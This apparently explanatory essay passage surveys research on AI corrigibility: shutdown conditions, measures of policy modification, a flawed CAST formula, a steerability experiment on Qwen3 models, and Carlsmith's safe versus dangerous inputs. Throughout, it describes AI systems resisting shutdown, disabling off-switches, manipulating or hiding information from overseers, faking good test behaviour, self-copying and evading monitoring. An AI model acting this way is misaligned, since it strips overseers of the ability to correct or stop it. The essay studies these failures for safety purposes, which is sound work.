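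The judge's rating also measures harm. The judge receives the goal of the attack and rates the run from 0 to 10, but it doesn't record separately whether the agent received a control signal or obeyed it. An agent that refused every dangerous request would therefore score well even if it ignored every order to stop, while one that did whatever users asked but always stopped when told to would score badly on any task where nobody told it to stop.

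Running each task with and without its control signal would show how much the signal influences the agent. If the agent finished the forbidden work 63% of the time with the signal and 65% without it, the signal would have almost no influence. If the rates were 63% and 95%, the agent would respond to the signal, but far too rarely. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their result fits either case.

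Reports describe agents that acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same aim by other steps. This is a real failure of control, but the reports don't include a count of these cases. The robots that finished closing the oven after their instruction changed are clearer evidence that a capable system may not respond to a new instruction.

### A policy that influences its overseer

The controllability score and Hobson's division of corrigibility into predictability and controllability both take the signal as given, but a policy may be able to influence which signal it receives. In Carey and Everitt's main example, a chatbot learns to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could obey every request to end the conversation while steering people away from making one.

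*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains why this could happen with almost any goal. An agent is less likely to achieve its goal if someone replaces that goal, so it has a reason to interfere with the replacement or to hide information from the people considering it. An agent that knows more than its overseer has more information it could hide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues note that earlier theory assumed people know everything the AI system knows.

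Turner's post *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, from 2021, measures how much a person can change the AI system itself. In its model, a person and an AI system act at the same time. Their actions change the world and can also change either one's policy, for instance when the person reprograms the system at a terminal. The measure is

max over p(π_H) of I(π_H; π′_AI)

Here π_H is the person's current policy and π′_AI is the AI system's policy at a chosen later time, with the starting situation and the system's current policy held fixed. Like channel capacity, the measure is the highest score that any mix of human policies can give.

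If the person can install any of four policies at the terminal, the score is 2 bits. If the system disables the terminal first, the score is 0, because its later policy is the same whatever the person does. In Turner's example, the person and the system decide whether to paint a room red or blue. Almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room leads the system to force one colour, which results in the lowest score.

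An AI system that mirrors a person, jumping left whenever the person jumps left, also scores low. Its actions depend entirely on the person's, so it would do very well on the controllability score used so far. But its policy remains "copy the person" whatever the person does, so the person has no influence over the policy. This matters if copying is a mistake, because no movement the person makes can stop it. By the same reasoning, a language model that follows every instruction would score 0 if nobody could change its weights.

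Manipulation lowers the score when it leads people with different aims to program the system in the same way. In Turner's example, after honest persuasion, people who like red shoes buy red and people who like blue shoes buy blue. If everyone buys red regardless of which color they like, someone has manipulated them.

A high score still doesn't mean that the person is safe. The system could do the opposite of each request, like the reversed robot at the crossroads, or kill the person just before making the change they asked for. The measure also ignores whether the available policies are good. A reader of the post imagined a world with 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the bad policies scores 166 bits, compared with 100 for the good ones. Turner presents the measure as one part of corrigibility and warns that a smart AI system could not safely optimize for it.

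### Three conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt add what the person wants. They study a single request to shut down and give three conditions:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever it receives the request, along with any other systems it has created. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is shutdown.
- Vigilance: the person makes the request whenever, on the information they have, they should expect a worse result from letting the system continue than from shutting it down.
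- Caution: shutting the system down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome with a value of 0.

The "do" in the formula means the tester imposes the request from outside the system. Without it, a system that prevented anyone from asking it to stop would count as obedient, because it would never have disobeyed.

Suppose a system's work is equally likely to be worth +4 or −10 to a person, and shutting it down is worth 0. If it always continues, the average is −3. If the person is vigilant and the system is obedient, the person stops it in the bad case, which raises the average to +2. If the system hides the signs that things are going badly, the person doesn't know to stop it, and the average falls back to −3.

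The third condition covers a system that makes itself indispensable. If shutting it down would now leave the person at −20, a vigilant person lets it continue even in the bad case, since −10 is better. The average is again −3, even though the system would have obeyed an instruction to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that the average can't be below 0 when all three conditions hold.

Carey and Everitt compare this with a system that shuts down whenever it should, whatever the person says. One version of their chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down at the right times, so its behaviour looks aligned with the user's values. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot is worth −1 to them, and shutting it down would be worth 0. An obedient system that keeps its user vigilant does at least as well as shutdown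 even after the user's values change, as long as the user stays vigilant. They prove that no other kind of system has this property.

The three conditions still allow manipulation. A system could cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person would rather accept the cure and the manipulation than shut the system down.

Building a system that meets the conditions is also hard. An older method, utility indifference, adds utility for shutting down so that the system gains nothing by avoiding it, but the system may still build helpers that won't shut down. A later method, causal indifference, has the system prepare for a shutdown request as if the system couldn't affect whether the request comes. This removes the reason to build such helpers, but gives the system no reason to keep people informed.

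Carey and Everitt's algorithm requires all three conditions and provably works if at least one policy can meet them. But vigilance and caution depend on what the person truly values. If developers could specify those values, they could build a system to pursue them directly and would have much less need for instructions. In practice they would have to approximate vigilance and caution, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or by favouring actions that people can reverse.

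In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes five objectives, weighted so that deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact all outrank the task. The proofs concern agents that already have these objectives, so developers would still need a way to train agents to have them.

### Harms's attempt at a formula

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose giving a system the overriding objective of empowering chosen people to guide, correct and control it. A system whose goal is to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who might interrupt the work. If its only aim is instead to keep those people in control, it works on the cure because they asked for it and stops when they tell it to.

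Harms tried to turn this aim into a formula in *CAST*, a series of posts. He started with power, the extent to which people get what they value through their own actions:

power = (value of the outcome when someone acts on their own values) − (value of the outcome, judged by the same values, when they act on other values)

His example is a queen who orders her favourite food 90% of the time. Her power is about 31 on his scale if her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and about 57 if they always do. If they instead read her expression and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders, she gets that dish more often, but her power is 0 because her orders don't affect what she is served.

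If the objective measured only power, a system could increase it by changing people's values to ones that are easier to satisfy. Harms therefore multiplied the increase in power by a measure of how similar people's values remain to what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He acknowledged that this was too strict, because even a useful conversation about philosophy can change someone's values.

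He later found a much worse flaw. The formula subtracts the second term, so a system can raise its score by making that term's outcome terrible. In the full formula, that outcome is what happens when a person's actions match their values, which is the normal case, but the formula scores it using a different set of values. A system that knew people's values well enough could get a high score by obeying when actions and values didn't match, which would almost never happen, and ruining the world when they matched.

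Harms has discarded the formula but still favours the goal. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he called the plan extremely dangerous and said it would be much wiser to slow down AI development if possible. His experience supports Turner's warning about optimizing for such measures. An imperfect measure can still help compare systems, but a capable system that maximizes it will look for the cases the measure's designer got wrong.

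### Who can send the signal?

Even if a policy never influences its overseer, someone other than the overseer may be able to steer it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes between authorized steerability, which lets builders and users get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers get behaviour that the builders forbid. A model needs high authorized steerability to be safe and low unauthorized steerability to be secure.

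His experiment used 76 scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, evade monitoring or do something similar. He added one of two short texts to the end of each prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and preserve its ability to act. The other required openness and compliance with human overrides. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour. The table shows how often responses did so for six versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.

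| Version of Qwen3 | With the encouraging text | With the forbidding text |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The models trained to follow instructions were easier to steer in both directions than the base models. Part of the effect of the forbidding text came from refusals, which made up 19.7% of the responses from the 30B Instruct model.

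Hoscilowicz also finds no sign here that more capable models are harder to steer. The larger Instruct and Thinking models showed less unwanted behaviour than the smaller ones when the text forbade it. But each model's percentage is based on only 71 scored responses, so the two Instruct models differ by a single response, two for the larger and three for the smaller. He advises against reading much into gaps of a few points.

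The experiment doesn't compare authorized and unauthorized senders. Both texts came at the end of the prompt, and nothing showed who had written them. If W stands for the sender, an operator would want

I(A;Z|S, W = authorized) to be high and I(A;Z|S, W = unauthorized) to be close to zero

To measure this, a tester would have to include conflicting instructions from an operator and an attacker in the same run. The attacks on Mancelle-3B come closer to this test because the model's operator had a channel that the prompt couldn't write to.

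Even a separate channel doesn't help once the weights are public. Hoscilowicz considers several remedies. Developers could remove dangerous capabilities, a form of the capability control that Siddiqui and colleagues recommend. They could also try to release a model that loses its general abilities when fine-tuned, which he regards as a deterrent at best. Running a model encrypted would protect its weights, but is still far too slow for large models. The only widely used solution is to keep the weights private and give people access to the model through the developer's servers, so that attackers can still write prompts but can't alter the network.

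### Control in a few hands

Keeping the weights private and defending against attackers protect a model from outsiders, but they do not prevent abuse by its owner, who keeps full control. A government or company that wants to do something terrible currently needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell the press. Perfectly obedient AI systems would make such abuse easier because they would do the work without objecting or reporting it. For example, they could read everyone's private messages, which once required a large staff.

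AI systems are easier to direct than people in some respects. A developer can choose everything a model learns from, try thousands of prompts on it, and restore it to an earlier state after each attempt. Most people can't afford to train a leading model, so this control may belong to only a few organizations.

However, running a trained model costs far less than training it, so its skills can become available to many people. Releasing the weights publicly spreads those skills further, which is an argument for release despite the risk of misuse. Carey and Everitt add that control makes it easier to hold designers and users responsible for what a system does, because a harmful act can be traced to an instruction. This works only if someone outside the group in charge can see the record of instructions.

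Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit what users can make a system do. They suggest that control by a democratic process may be better, but acknowledge that a majority can also make inappropriate requests. Any such limit reduces controllability for the people it restrains. The limit harms trust less if the system refuses openly than if it silently overrides them.

Another way to reduce the danger is to separate the power to stop a system from the power to command it. A person who can only stop a system can't make it spy on anyone, so many people could hold that power while only a few could give the system new tasks, within limits. But Carey and Everitt point out that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, so if many people could send a stop signal, some could use it for sabotage. The system would need a safe way to hand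 over its work before it shut down.

### From safe tests to dangerous situations

A policy that obeys the right person in every test might still disobey when disobedience could succeed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a dangerous input if the AI system has a real opportunity to go rogue in it, and a safe input otherwise. An agent that manages a copy of a computer network in a sealed test faces a safe input, but it may face a dangerous one when it has administrator rights on the real network.

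His picture of how to make such a system safe has four steps:

1. Make sure the system follows instructions on safe inputs, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure it isn't faking, which would mean behaving well in tests in a way that misleads people about how it will behave elsewhere.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until there is good reason to expect that it will follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
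4. On those inputs, give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

The first step is to make the policy controllable, and the last is to use that control to make it safe. The two steps in between are needed because developers can't safely test the behaviour they care about most. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

If an agent follows instructions in 10,000 independent tests on safe inputs without a failure, its failure rate on similar inputs is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But even more of these tests would put no limit on its failure rate on dangerous inputs, unless there is separate evidence that it behaves the same way on both. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about the KL penalty relies on a similar gap, since past data can't rule out a program that behaves well until some event that has never happened before.

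Faking makes the gap harder to close, because a system trying to hide a difference will tend to defeat tests designed to find it. If developers can rule out faking, they can study ordinary causes of failure on safe inputs. For example, they could train an agent to follow instructions on small budgets, give it a much larger one in a simulation, and see whether it still obeys. They could also look for the cause inside the network, or build agents from parts whose communication people can read. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of this research.

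He doesn't present the four steps as a solution and doubts that they even amount to a plan. He thinks the first three are very difficult and the fourth is comparatively straightforward. Writing an instruction such as "never disable your off switch" may well be easy, but the fourth step also assumes that the people in charge want to give it.

Harms has become more pessimistic about correcting such systems step by step. He expects the visible flaws to disappear long before a system has fully learned to accept correction, so its developers would need a theory to work out what else to check. An engineer who repairs a noisy engine can run it to find out whether the repair removed the fault or only the noise, but running a very capable AI system in real use might risk disaster.

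Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is somewhat more hopeful. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will end up with alien motives and that this is likely to be fatal. Carlsmith agrees that small flaws could be disastrous in a system that pursues long-term goals with extreme force, but he thinks people don't need to build such systems, particularly at intermediate levels of capability. A system that follows instructions could have strange motives and still be safe, as long as it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives.

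He acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem of faking or of getting the first critical case right. A system with long-term goals of its own might also obey the letter of a rule and look for the nearest strategy the rule doesn't block. If its instructions forbid it to copy itself to another server, for example, it might persuade an employee to make the copy.
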